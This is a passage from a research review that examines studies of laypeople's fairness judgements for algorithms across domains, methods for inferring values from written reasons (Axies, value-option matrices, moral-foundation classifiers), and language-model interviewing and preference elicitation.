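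Studies using other methods have found preferences for other fairness criteria. In a review of earlier work, *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in a study by Harrison and colleagues preferred equal false positive rates for bail decisions, while those in a study by Cheng and colleagues preferred equalised odds for predicting child maltreatment. *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (2024) describes the second preference as slight. The method probably accounts for part of the variation, because different studies found different preferences for bail and crime prediction, which are almost the same domain.

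People may judge fairness by more than one criterion. *I think this is fair* (2025) offered participants eight criteria and the option of writing their own. Ten participants used three criteria and eight used two. Many chose criteria that compare individuals, or that compare groups only after allowing for relevant differences. An experiment that assigns everyone to one of four group criteria can't record such views.

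### Dividing a loan

Participants in Srivastava and colleagues' experiment judged algorithms. In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2019) instead asked people to judge how a loan officer should divide $50,000 between two applicants. The 200 participants in their first experiment knew only the applicants' repayment rates. They rated the fairness of giving all the money to the applicant with the higher rate, splitting it equally, and splitting it in proportion to the rates.

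The researchers chose these options to represent definitions of fairness from computer science. The rule that similar people be treated similarly always allows an equal split. The rule that a worse applicant never be favoured over a better one allows all three options. Calibrated fairness, which gives people shares in proportion to their merit, allows only the proportional split.

Participants rated the proportional split as fairer than the equal split for every pair of repayment rates. They also rated it as fairer than giving everything to the better applicant when the rates were 55% and 50%, or 70% and 40%. Their ratings of these last two options did not differ significantly when the rates were 90% and 10%, or 100% and 20%.

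This shows that repayment rates mattered to people, but it is weaker evidence for calibrated fairness. The proportional split always lies between the other two options, and some participants may simply have liked a compromise. The researchers also simplified the definition. In its original form, shares depend on how often one applicant repays when the other does not. If the two applicants' repayments are independent, the rules give quite different amounts:

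| Repayment rates | Proportional split shown to participants | Split under the original definition |
|---|---|---|
| 55% and 50% | $26,200 and $23,800 | $27,500 and $22,500 |
| 70% and 40% | $31,800 and $18,200 | $38,900 and $11,100 |
| 90% and 10% | $45,000 and $5,000 | $49,400 and $600 |
| 100% and 20% | $41,700 and $8,300 | $50,000 and $0 |

In the last row, the original definition gives everything to the better applicant, because that applicant always repays and so never defaults when the other would repay. The participants therefore endorsed a milder rule than the original definition.

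In a second experiment, 1,800 other people also learned the applicants' race. The proportional split remained the most popular overall. But when the rates were 70% and 40%, participants rated an equal split fairer than giving everything to the better applicant only if that applicant was white. All three definitions treat race as irrelevant, so none accounts for this difference. Saxena and colleagues interpret their results as showing support for affirmative action.

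The loan experiments covered only lending, so they can't show whether lending differs from other domains. Their participants rewarded merit, while participants who judged crime and cancer predictions mostly ignored the true outcomes. The difference in tasks alone could explain this contrast, since one task was to divide money between two people and the other was to spot a discriminatory algorithm.

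### Changing the facts within one domain

People's preferred criterion can also change when the domain stays the same. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, gave 85 people 28 questions about one hospital that uses AI to detect cancer in patients of two races. Some questions said how accurate a separate model for each race would be, and some said how much training data each race had. In one question, the separate models were right 88% of the time for Race A and 78% for Race B. Participants then rated the fairness of systems with these accuracies:

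- 88% for both races
- 83% for both races
- 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B

Participants favoured equal accuracy when the separate models performed equally well or the question didn't mention them. When the models differed, participants tended to think a system was fairer if it kept the difference. This seems odd, because 88% accuracy for both races would leave nobody worse off. Perhaps some participants thought 78% was the highest accuracy possible for Race B, and distrusted a system with a higher reported figure.

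According to the paper's abstract, people accepted gaps especially when these matched imbalances in the training data, but according to its introduction, such imbalances made gaps less acceptable. The participants came largely from a university's electrical engineering and computer science mailing lists, graduate dormitories and data science groups on LinkedIn, so they probably knew more about training data than most patients do.

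Still, the experiment illustrates a difficulty for any comparison of domains. If a few facts can change which system people consider fair in one hospital, people may judge a bank differently from a hospital because they assume different facts about it, as a universalist would expect.

### Stakes, accuracy and equality

One fact that varies between domains is how much harm a mistake does. Srivastava and colleagues expected people to care more about accuracy, compared with equality, when the stakes are high. In a separate survey, they asked which of these algorithms was morally preferable:

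| | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| Second | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| Third | 86% | 86% | 86% |

As the researchers expected, participants gave more weight to accuracy for skin cancer than for flu, and for predictions that determine jail time than for those that set bail. But bail is a doubtful example of low stakes, since a defendant who can't pay it stays in jail.

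The options also make accuracy more appealing than it might be in other comparisons. The third algorithm is less accurate than the first for both women and men, so it achieves equality only by making everyone worse off. Someone who cares deeply about women's health could therefore prefer the first. The second algorithm is a better test, because women gain one percentage point of accuracy while men lose seven.

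A larger survey doesn't fit the idea that high stakes favour accuracy. Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, asked about two high-stakes systems, which diagnose disease and predict loan repayment, and two low-stakes ones, which match advertisements to web users and recommend films. Participants decided whether the developers should prioritise fairness or performance if they conflicted. Performance here meant mainly useful, accurate and prompt results:

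| System | Stakes | What participants tended to prioritise |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | High | Performance |
| Loans | High | Fairness |
| Advertising | Low | Fairness |
| Film recommendations | Low | Performance |

Answers moved towards performance by about half a standard deviation when the question was about diagnosis or film recommendations rather than loans. Both shifts are sizeable, but they don't match the stakes, which are higher for a diagnosis than for a film recommendation. One possible explanation is that patients and viewers usually benefit from an accurate prediction about themselves, while a bank may use one to turn applicants down. Jakesch and colleagues did not test this.

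*People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) conflicts with the result for loans. The study randomly assigned 777 people in the United States to one of four domains, and 75% of those who chose between fairness and accuracy for mortgages chose accuracy. The wording may explain the disagreement. Jakesch and colleagues described fairness as treating everyone equally, whatever their race, gender, sexual orientation or ability, and warned that it might make predictions "less accurate". In the 2026 study, the biased system favoured brunettes, and removing the bias completely made the results "highly incorrect". Someone might tolerate a small advantage for brunettes but not for white applicants.

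In their written answers, many participants in the study by Bosri and colleagues regarded a wrong result as unfair in itself, for example if it made low-risk customers pay too much. They were therefore choosing between two kinds of unfairness, but the survey recorded their choices as preferences for accuracy over fairness.

### How much fairness counts, and for whom

Jakesch and colleagues also measured how much weight people give to fairness. They surveyed 743 people chosen to match the US census, 755 crowd workers and 175 AI practitioners. Removing everyone who had failed more than one attention check left 516, 607 and 140 people. The census sample lost almost a third of its members, so it may match the US population less closely.

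Participants first picked the five most important values for AI systems from a list of 12. In the census sample, 76% picked safety, and more than 60% picked performance, privacy and accountability. AI practitioners picked fairness more often than the general public did, and picked safety and performance less often.

Later, participants rated how important fairness was for a particular system. Ratings were lowest for film recommendations, about 0.75 standard deviations below those for loans. The difference from loans was about 0.4 standard deviations for advertising and was not statistically significant for diagnosis. The largest difference between systems was about three times the difference between practitioners and the general public.

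In these ratings, practitioners gave fairness less importance than the public did, although they had picked it more often from the list. Both results can hold because practitioners gave most values lower ratings. Their choices from the list suggest that they put fairness higher among their priorities than the public does, but a designer who compared only the raw ratings would conclude that they care less about it.

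Jakesch and colleagues estimate that differences in political leaning account for about 27% of the gap between practitioners and the public in how they evaluate fairness. About 52% of practitioners described themselves as liberal, compared with 26% of the census sample, and liberals were more likely to put fairness above performance. The researchers were surprised that people who had experienced discrimination were no more likely than others to do so.

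Most of the disagreement was between individuals. The type of system, the sample and all the personal characteristics together explained only about 12% of the variation in fairness ratings. Data on a stakeholder's job, politics and ethnicity would therefore do little to help an AI system predict how important that person considers fairness.

The survey used the same definition of fairness for every system, which helps separate how important people consider fairness from what they take it to mean. But Jakesch and colleagues did not examine whether people understood the definition the same way. A viewer might take a fair film service to be one that suggests films from every culture, while a loan applicant might think of equal approval rates. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) points out that the survey also reveals little about why people ranked the values as they did.

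### Fairness against privacy

The clearest differences between domains in the study by Bosri and colleagues came when fairness conflicted with privacy. The table shows the share of participants who chose accuracy over fairness, and the share who chose fairness over a form of privacy that stops employees from estimating how many women are in the training data:

| | Sentencing | Hiring | Mortgages | Health insurance |
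|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over fairness | 80% | 68% | 75% | 78% |
| Fairness over privacy | 73% | 67% | 43% | 44% |

The answers in the first row don't differ significantly between domains, but with only about 100 people per domain for each question, the 12-point gap between sentencing and hiring could still be real. The differences in the second row are significant, with a Cramér's V of roughly 0.2 (0 means the domain makes no difference to the answer, and 1 means it determines the answer).

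The participants also chose between fairness and individual privacy, and again preferred fairness for sentencing and hiring but privacy for mortgages and insurance. This comparison is harder to interpret because the sensitive information differed between domains. For example, it was a criminal record for hiring and mental health for insurance. Some participants said that employers should know about criminal records, so their answers may depend more on the type of information than on hiring itself. The question about the number of women avoids this problem because it concerned the same information in every domain. But the same people answered both questions, so one may have influenced the other.

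The domain also affected whether people wanted a machine to decide at all. For sentencing, 33% found an automated system acceptable, and acceptance was below half in every domain. Someone who prefers fairness to privacy in an automated sentencing system may still not want such a system to exist.

### Which groups come to mind

Lima and colleagues compared hiring (598 people) with bail (595 people). Participants in three conditions read about an algorithm that prioritised groups that had historically faced discrimination, prioritised historically favoured groups, or treated all groups alike. Those in a fourth condition were not told how the algorithm treated different groups.

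In both domains, participants considered equal treatment the fairest. The type of algorithm explained about 19% of the variation in fairness ratings for hiring and 24% for bail, after allowing for the other experimental conditions. Participants rated prioritising disadvantaged groups as fairer than prioritising favoured groups in hiring, but rated the two about equally badly in bail decisions.

Participants' political views affected their attitudes to the algorithms in the hiring experiment, and their race affected those attitudes in the bail experiment. These effects were small, explaining 2% to 3% of the variation. The researchers analysed the experiments separately, so a significant effect in one and not the other doesn't establish that the domains differ. They also recruited the two samples separately, and the people in the bail experiment were slightly older and more conservative.

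Lima and colleagues compared the domains directly on one question, which asked participants to name historically marginalised groups. People mentioned racial minorities and people on low incomes more often after reading about bail, and women and LGBTQ+ people more often after reading about hiring. The largest difference, for mentions of women (or occasionally men), had a Cramér's V of 0.18. The domain can therefore change what people mean by a value as well as how much weight they give it. Two people could agree that an algorithm should help marginalised groups but have different groups in mind, and one person might think of different groups in different domains. A system that learned only that people support "helping the marginalised" would need to ask whom they meant.

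Telling participants about the history of discrimination had no significant effect on how they judged the algorithms. Minor changes in wording may not matter much either. *Who Gets What, According to Whom?* (2021) varied the service on offer, the severity of the situation and how the question was asked. The type of service and respondents' politics affected who they thought should receive it, while the form of the question rarely did. This is better evidence that the domain matters than a comparison of separate studies. But bigger changes in wording, such as replacing bias against a race with bias in favour of brunettes, could still have larger effects.

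### Comparing people with themselves

In all these comparisons, each person answered a given question about only one domain. If the researchers assign people at random, as Bosri and colleagues did, this design can show that the domain changes the average answer, but not how many people would change their own answers.

Suppose 60% of one sample choose fairness over accuracy for hiring, and 60% of another choose it for lending. The share of people who would answer differently in the other domain could be anywhere from 0%, if the same people want fairness in both, to 80%, if 40% want it only in hiring, 40% only in lending and 20% in both. Similarly, if the two samples in the crime and cancer experiment represent the same population, anywhere from 7% to 47% of people could support demographic parity in one domain but not the other.

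The averages may be enough for a government that sets one rule per domain. But a system that learns one person's values in a hospital and applies them in a job centre needs data on how that person's judgements change between the two settings.

The direct way to find out whether the domain changes people's judgments is to ask the same people about several domains. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) does this with university students in Bangladesh, who judge ride-sharing, beauty filters, advertising, educational recommendations and AI assistants. But these services differ in many ways, so a student's answer may change because of the error rather than the domain.

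A weakness of this design is that participants notice what changes. When asked about a hospital after a bank, some may think the researcher expects a different answer, and others may repeat their first answer to appear consistent. Researchers can limit the problem by randomising the order and first comparing only the answers to each person's opening scenario. They should also repeat a question within one domain to see how many people change their answers anyway. If 20% change their answers within a domain and 25% change them between domains, the domain explains very little of the switching.

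There is much less evidence on differences between countries. Lima, Saxena, Jakesch, Bosri and their colleagues all surveyed people in the United States. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites an earlier review which found that data on how citizens perceive algorithmic fairness came almost exclusively from Western democracies, and that studies defined it in different ways. The Bangladeshi survey helps fill the gap, but comparing its students with American crowd workers wouldn't separate the effect of country from those of age, education and the questions asked. *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* argues for evaluating fairness criteria in several countries and relating people's choices to their personal characteristics. Researchers would also need to check that translated questions mean the same thing, since a difference between two words for "fair" could look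 like a difference between two countries' values.

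## Inferring values from the reasons people write

In most of the surveys and experiments in the last section, researchers told participants which values to consider. Jakesch and colleagues, for example, gave people a list of 12. If such a list leaves out something that people care about, their answers won't reveal it, but written reasons can, because people choose the words themselves. Researchers use these reasons to find out which values matter in a context, and then to estimate how each person ranks them.

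### Drawing up a list of values

Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2022), in *What Values should an Agent Align with?*, describe Axies, a method for drawing up a list of values from thousands of written comments. A small group of annotators reads some of the comments, and software decides which ones:

1. A language model turns each comment into a list of 768 numbers, so that comments with similar meanings get similar numbers.
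2. Each annotator works alone and reads one comment at a time. The software always picks the comment least like those the group has already read and the values this annotator has already noted. If a comment expresses a new value, the annotator adds a name and some keywords.
3. The annotators stop when many comments in a row have added nothing new.
4. The group then combines its lists. The software shows the two most similar values first, and the annotators merge them, reword them or keep both.
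5. For each remaining value, the group writes down what someone who holds it in this context is trying to achieve.

One Dutch resident, for instance, wanted nursing homes to allow visitors again because they believed loneliness was a bigger killer than the coronavirus. A comment like this could lead to the value "mental health", which one group described with keywords such as loneliness and stress.

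The reading order favours unusual comments, so a value that few people mention is more likely to get onto the list. For the same reason, the annotators can't tell from their reading how common each value is.

Liscio and colleagues tested Axies on comments from two Dutch consultations in spring 2020. One, on relaxing COVID-19 measures, had 59,461 comments, and the other, on energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, had 3,221. Two groups of three researchers each produced a list for both contexts. Reading took each person a little over an hour per context, and combining the lists took each group just under two hours. The groups found different values related to fairness and equality:

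| Context | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 measures | Fairness | Equality |
| Energy policy | Distributional justice, equal opportunities, regional benefits | Fairness, local benefit |

To compare the lists, crowd workers labelled 100 comments from each context with the values on each list. The second group's "fairness" in energy policy corresponded to both "equal opportunities" and "regional benefits" on the first group's list. A system using the second group's list could therefore learn that a resident cares about fairness without learning which of those two values the resident means.

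Liscio and colleagues consider the two groups' lists consistent, because every value on one list overlapped with at least one on the other. This is a lenient test, since two values count as overlapping if crowd workers gave both labels to a single comment.

### Are the specific lists better than a general one?

The researchers also compared the Axies lists with Schwartz's ten general values, which include security, tradition and benevolence. Two policy specialists rated, from 1 to 5, how much it would help a policymaker to know citizens' views on each value. They didn't know which list a value came from.

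In both contexts, they rated the context's own values higher than the general ones. The researchers compared every specific value with every general one, then subtracted the share of pairs in which the general value was rated higher from the share in which the specific value was. The difference was 92 percentage points for energy. It was smaller for COVID-19, at 66 points, perhaps because the pandemic affected so many parts of life that general values were more useful.

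Fairness was less tied to one context than most of the specific values. On average, the specialists rated "fairness" and "equality", from the COVID-19 lists, above 3 for energy policy too, but they rated "equal opportunities", from the energy comments, below 3. This suggests that policymakers would want to know about fairness in both contexts, though it may not mean the same thing in each.

The 72 crowd workers found the energy values less clear than the general ones, and the COVID-19 values about as clear. But when they labelled comments, they used the energy and COVID-19 values more often than the general ones and agreed more about where they applied. Agreement was still low for every list, and only two of the general values reached a fair level.

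This evaluation's main weakness is that nobody asked the residents who wrote the comments whether the lists captured what they cared about. The annotators and specialists were all highly educated, between 20 and 35 years old, and living in the Netherlands. Liscio and colleagues also did not compare Axies with a version in which annotators read random comments, so it is unclear how much the software helped.

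### From points to values

A list of values doesn't show how each person ranks them. In the study introduced in the first section, Liscio and colleagues tried to estimate each resident's ranking from how they divided their 100 points among the six energy policies and the reasons they gave. Of the 1,376 participants, 876 explained at least one of their choices, giving 3,229 written reasons in total.

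The study used values that its own annotators had found in the reasons, not the Axies lists. The annotators found 18, but to keep the analysis manageable the researchers used only the five with at least 250 mentions. None of the five is fairness or equality, although both Axies groups found such values in comments from the same consultation. A cut-off like this removes values that matter greatly to only a few people.

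The researchers then built a value-option matrix, a table that records which values are relevant to which policies. A cell contains 1 if at least 20 reasons for that policy, from all participants together, mentioned the value, and 0 otherwise. To estimate the importance of a value to one participant, they add up the points that the participant gave to the policies for which the value is relevant. In matrix notation, this is U = VO × C, where VO is the matrix, C is the participant's points and U is the resulting scores. Here is the paper's example:

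| | Municipality leads | Residents do it themselves | Market decides | A few large sites | Energy storage | Major energy supplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Points* | *10* | *20* | *30* | *20* | *0* | *20* | |
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Nature and landscape | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 70 |
| Leadership | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80 |
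| Self-determination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 |

Nature and landscape, for example, scores 10 + 20 + 20 + 0 + 20 = 70. The participant's estimated ranking is cost-effectiveness first, followed by cooperation, nature and landscape, leadership, and self-determination.

These scores give very little information about a participant's values. Cost-effectiveness has a 1 in every column, so it comes first, or ties for first, however the participant divides the points. The first two policies, which received more than half of participants' points on average, have a 1 in every row, so points for them raise all five values equally. Someone who gave all 100 points to "residents do it themselves" would seem to care equally about leadership and self-determination.

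The matrix also doesn't show how often people mentioned a value. Leadership came up in 349 reasons for letting the municipality lead, and self-determination in 20 reasons for storage, but both cells contain 1.

### When a reason overrides a choice

This table starts out the same for everyone, but a participant's own reasons can correct it. Suppose the participant in the example says she supports the market option because somebody has to take charge (leadership), and a few large sites because the rest of the landscape would stay as it is (nature and landscape).

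The ranking based on her points puts cost-effectiveness, cooperation, and nature and landscape above leadership, but her reason for the market option mentions only leadership. The method therefore treats the other three values as irrelevant to her support for the market and changes their cells in that column to 0. Cost-effectiveness and cooperation lose 30 points each, while nature and landscape was already at 0. Her second reason likewise removes the 20 points that cost-effectiveness got from the large sites.

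| | Points alone | With her reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Nature and landscape | 70 | 70 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60 |
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 50 |
| Cooperation | 80 | 50 |
| Self-determination | 30 | 30 |

Two short comments moved cost-effectiveness from first place to a tie for third. If she had mentioned either of the tied values anywhere, a tie-breaking rule would have put that value ahead.

Another rule compares the reasons a person gives for different options. If someone supports the municipality's option because of leadership and the residents' option because of self-determination, the method removes self-determination from the municipality's option and leadership from the residents' option.

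These corrections only change ones to zeros. If someone supports storage because they value leadership, the method doesn't raise leadership, because its cell for storage is 0 and stays 0. The method can therefore lower values that a participant leaves out, but it can't raise a value that a participant gives as an unusual reason.

The argument for putting reasons first comes from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that valuing is "deliberatively consequential". To value something is, in part, to treat it as a reason when deciding what to do. *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, gives the example of Alice, who values online privacy. She may still post a photo of her conference talk because recognition matters more to her in that case. But if privacy never counts as a reason for her in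 any relevant situation, she probably doesn't value it.

This premise is plausible, but the method needs a stronger one. Alice never considers privacy, whereas the method relies on what a participant leaves out of one comment. Someone who writes a single sentence about leadership may also care about cost but have thought it too obvious to mention.

### Comparing the estimates with human judges

To test the estimates, the researchers asked two evaluators who knew the consultation to read participants' points and reasons. For pairs of values, the evaluators said which one the participant ranked higher, that the two were tied, or that they didn't know. When the evaluators agreed, the combined method matched their answer 2.64 times as often as the method that used only points.

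Several features of the test make this figure look better than it is:

- The method that used only points was a weak opponent, since it put cost-effectiveness first for everybody.
- The researchers picked pairs of values from rankings on which the methods differed, so the figure doesn't apply to an ordinary pair.
- The evaluators read the written reasons, so their answers were likely to resemble those of any method that relied on the same reasons.

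Simply counting how often each participant mentioned each value worked almost as well as the combined method, so the points added little once the reasons were available, at least with this matrix.

The figure also depends on details of the method. Siebert and colleagues had reported 3.31 instead of 2.64. In their matrix, they marked cooperation as relevant to the large sites, although only 17 reasons mentioned it, below the threshold of 20. They also passed only the ranking from one step to the next, while the later version passes on the corrected matrix as well.

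Whether values are inferred from points or reasons greatly affects what the municipality would learn. Leadership came last in the average ranking based on points but first in the average ranking based on reasons. However, 76% of the mentions of leadership came from people explaining their support for one policy, whose description said that the municipality "takes the lead". Some of them may have been repeating the description rather than expressing a value of their own.

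The combined method makes no corrections for the 500 participants who wrote no reasons. Their estimated rankings all put cost-effectiveness first or tied for first, so a town that averaged everyone's rankings would exaggerate the importance of cost-effectiveness.

### Outside judges as the standard

In 269 cases, both evaluators compared the same pair of values for the same participant. They agreed in 122 of them (45%). Their kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.247.

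A method that copied the first evaluator perfectly would therefore have been wrong more often than right by the second evaluator's standard. Using only the comparisons on which the evaluators agreed avoids choosing between them, but these are probably the easier cases, in which the participant stated a value clearly. We can't assume the method does as well on the other 147.

The evaluators also answered "I do not know" in 281 of their 1,047 comparisons. The method ranks these participants' values anyway. A more cautious system would leave two values unranked when there is too little evidence to compare them, as the evaluators did.

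Even perfect agreement would not have shown that the evaluators were right, because both could misread someone in the same way. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that asking the participants themselves would be best. People can misjudge their own motives, but a participant at least knows whether she left out cost because it didn't matter or because she took it for granted. Outside evaluators are useful for checking whether software interprets comments roughly as people do, which is much easier than checking whether it has found someone's values.

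### Questioning the most inconsistent people first

Going back to every participant takes time, so Liscio and colleagues looked for a way to choose whom to ask. They proposed starting with the people whose points implied a ranking most different from the one their reasons implied, and asking them whether the software had labeled their reasons correctly. Each answer would correct that person's ranking and help train the software to label other people's reasons.

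The distance between two rankings depends on how each one orders every pair of values. A pair in opposite order adds 2, and a pair tied in only one ranking adds 1. Five values make ten pairs, so the largest possible distance is 20. The average distance between a participant's two rankings was 8, equivalent to reversing four of the ten pairs.

No participant actually answered a question in the test. The researchers gave the software the annotators' labels for 10% of the participants, then added the labels for 39 more people in each round. They compared three ways of choosing what to add next:

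- the people whose points and reasons conflicted most
- random people
- the individual reasons about which the software was least certain

All three improved the software at about the same rate, and the proposed strategy did not clearly improve the estimated rankings either. One problem was that it tended to select people who had written very little. Someone who gives only one reason has a ranking full of ties, which is far from the ranking based on points even if the two don't contradict each other.

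Asking people could still be useful despite this result. The simulated answers only supplied correct labels, but a real participant who was told that her points and reasons conflicted might change either, or explain why they don't conflict.

### Moving a classifier to a new domain

A city with thousands of comments would need software to label the values in them. In the energy study, a Dutch language model trained on the annotators' labels reached an F1 score of 0.64, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of all correct labels that it finds. The researchers trained and tested the model on text from the same consultation, and such classifiers usually do worse on text from other sources.

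Most evidence on inferring values from written reasons comes from classifiers that look for "moral foundations", broad moral concerns that psychologists have proposed: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In 2022, Liscio and colleagues tested such classifiers across domains, but as *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) points out, the domains were seven topics within one collection of tweets.

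Classifier performance can drop much more when moving between two websites in one direction than in the other. In *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models* (2025), a classifier trained on tweets scored 0.77 on other tweets but only 0.62 on Reddit comments. The score of one trained on Reddit comments fell by 0.015 on tweets. The Reddit collection covers everyday morality as well as politics, which may have prepared the classifier for a wider range of texts.

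The newest comparison is by Fu and Rizoiu (2026), in *Less Is Moral*. It includes Mformer, a classifier trained on tweets, Reddit comments and news, and their own model, CHARM. CHARM learned from part of the same data and from tweets in which people had marked the words that justified each label. The comparison also includes MoVa, which Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MoVa*, developed as a prompt for general language models, with no training on labelled texts. These are the F1 scores:

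| Texts | Mformer | CHARM | MoVa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Reddit comments | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| News | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| *New to Mformer and CHARM:* | | | |
| Debate arguments | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Everyday rules of thumb | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Rules of thumb about chatbot replies | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Short scenarios from psychology | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
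| Brazilian Instagram comments | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

Mformer's average falls from 0.65 on the first three collections to just under 0.48 on the four new English ones. MoVa's average rises from 0.47 to 0.55 across the same collections, so Mformer's drop probably comes from the change of collections rather than from harder texts. CHARM's average falls less, from 0.66 to 0.54, but is no better than MoVa's on the new English texts. All three score poorly on the Brazilian comments, even though CHARM's training data included some Portuguese.

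Part of MoVa's success comes from asking about all the values at once. When Chen and colleagues asked a language model about each foundation separately, its F1 for authority in Reddit comments was 0.21, compared with 0.43 when they asked about all five together. Values often occur together in a text, so evidence that a comment is about loyalty can improve the model's prediction of whether it is also about authority.

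Some of the recorded errors are debatable, since the software can disagree with human labels without being wrong. For example, MoVa assigned the value of liberty to a statement that people should be free to choose their relationships, which counted as an error because annotators had not.

Chen and colleagues warn against using the labels for individual texts without further checks, because totals over many texts are more reliable. This seriously limits the labels' use for estimating one person's values. In the example above, if the software had missed the participant's remark about the landscape, cost-effectiveness would have tied for first place instead of third. Errors like this may partly cancel out in a report on the whole town, but not in that participant's own ranking.

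Better transfer between contexts would not show what writers mean by a value. A classifier that recognises "fairness" in both energy comments and hospital complaints gives them the same label, whether the writers want equal shares, priority for those in need, or benefits for their region. To tell these meanings apart, the system needs values defined for each context, like those from Axies, and then new labelled examples or a prompt that explains those values.

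### Are the reasons only rationalisations?

People may not know why they chose something, or may prefer not to say. "The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail" (Haidt, 2001) argues that moral choices come from intuition rather than reasoning. If so, a written reason may be a justification the person found afterwards.

A resident might oppose wind turbines because they would spoil the view from his house, but write that the town must protect the Frisian landscape, which sounds less selfish. An annotator would record "nature and landscape", and the method would use that label to override what his points implied. If many people do this, their written reasons will exaggerate respectable values such as fairness and hide self-interest.

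Liscio and colleagues reply that they want to support public participation and make its results more legitimate, not model how individuals make moral decisions. They treat valuing as a process of deliberation. On this view, a town needs to know which reasons residents are willing to give each other in public, whatever first caused their opinions. Someone who finds a reason after forming an opinion can still sincerely accept it and act on it in other cases.

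I think this reply works for some purposes and not for others, depending on what the town wants to do with the answers.

The reply is convincing if the town wants to explain a policy to its residents, because the explanation has to use reasons they accept. It is less convincing if the town wants to predict what residents will put up with. This man would oppose a plan that put a turbine in front of his house, even if the plan protected the landscape, which is the value he wrote down.

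To tell the two motives apart, the town could ask him a follow-up question about a site in unspoiled countryside that he can't see from his house. If he objects to that site too, he probably does care about the landscape. If he doesn't, the reason he wrote was at best part of why he objected.

Conflicts between points and reasons can also be genuine, since people don't always act on values they sincerely hold. Liscio and colleagues suggest showing participants the conflict so that they can change their points or add to their reasons. The method they tested instead settles every conflict in favour of the reasons. This is a normative assumption, and inverse reinforcement learning needs a similar one, but here a participant can read the result and object to it.

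## Language models as interviewers and as stand-ins for stakeholders

One follow-up question could have shown whether the man who opposed wind turbines cared about the landscape or about the view from his house. A town can't send an interviewer to thousands of residents, but it can use a language model to interview them all at once. Researchers also use language models to predict people's answers without asking them and to look for values in the conversations people already have with AI assistants.

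### Interviews by language models

Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 university students to text interviews led by either a person or a small language model. The interviews were about seeking help with one's studies, so the results are evidence about interviewing in general rather than about values in particular. The researchers wrote the main questions for both groups, and the model only added follow-ups.

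The interviews took about as long in both groups, but the model asked more than twice as many questions and obtained about 65% more text. Two coders rated how specific the answers were on a five-point scale, and their ratings showed no clear difference between the groups. With so few students, though, the true difference could be as large as three quarters of a point. On the first day, the model repeated questions and once wrote long passages unrelated to the interview. The researchers discarded its four interviews from that day and revised the system.

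Interviews can uncover concerns that a questionnaire leaves out. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), model-led interviews about public opinion revealed considerations and arguments that a comprehensive set of standard questions had missed.

### Generative elicitation

An AI system that has to act for someone needs answers that help it predict what that person would decide. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested this with generative elicitation, in which a language model writes each question in light of the earlier answers. They used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023:

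1. GPT-4 receives a topic and the conversation so far, and writes the next question.
2. The person answers in their own words. This continues for five minutes.
3. The person judges a set of new cases.
4. GPT-4 reads the conversation and predicts the probability that the person said "yes" to each case.

Each of the 388 participants gave their preferences on one of three topics: which online articles they would like to read, which email addresses a website should accept, or when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. Some answered open-ended questions, some yes-or-no questions, and others judged cases that GPT-4 invented. Participants in another group each wrote a paragraph about their preferences.

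If GPT-4 gives "yes" a probability of 80%, it scores 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no. Li and colleagues measured how much this score improved per minute of interviewing, which favored methods that raised the score quickly.

All three kinds of interview led to significantly better predictions of people's views on stealing bread than GPT-4 made with no information about them. Yes-or-no questions also did better than written paragraphs on every topic, but the difference for bread was not statistically significant. The study had only 20 to 30 people per method on each topic, so it could easily have missed a real advantage. It gives good evidence that a short interview reveals something about a person's moral views, but not that it reveals more than a written paragraph.

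The email task suggests why questions might help. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu". Similarly, someone who writes that every family should get the same food ration may not have thought of families with a newborn. A question about such a family would show whether they really hold that rule.

### The moral graph

Generative elicitation describes one person at a time. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) wanted to combine many people's values while keeping track of the situations where each applies. They asked 500 people, chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation, how a chatbot should respond to a contentious request. One of the three requests came from a Christian girl considering an abortion.

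GPT-4 interviewed the participants about what they pay attention to when making such a choice. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, the researchers count a criterion as a value only if it is not merely a means to something else. For example, if you are choosing a restaurant to reconnect with a friend, looking for one that is quiet enough for an intimate conversation expresses a value, but looking for one that is open does not.

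When a participant offered a slogan, such as "abortion is murder", GPT-4 could ask about a choice they had made or a person they admired. For 97% of participants, the interview produced a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to.

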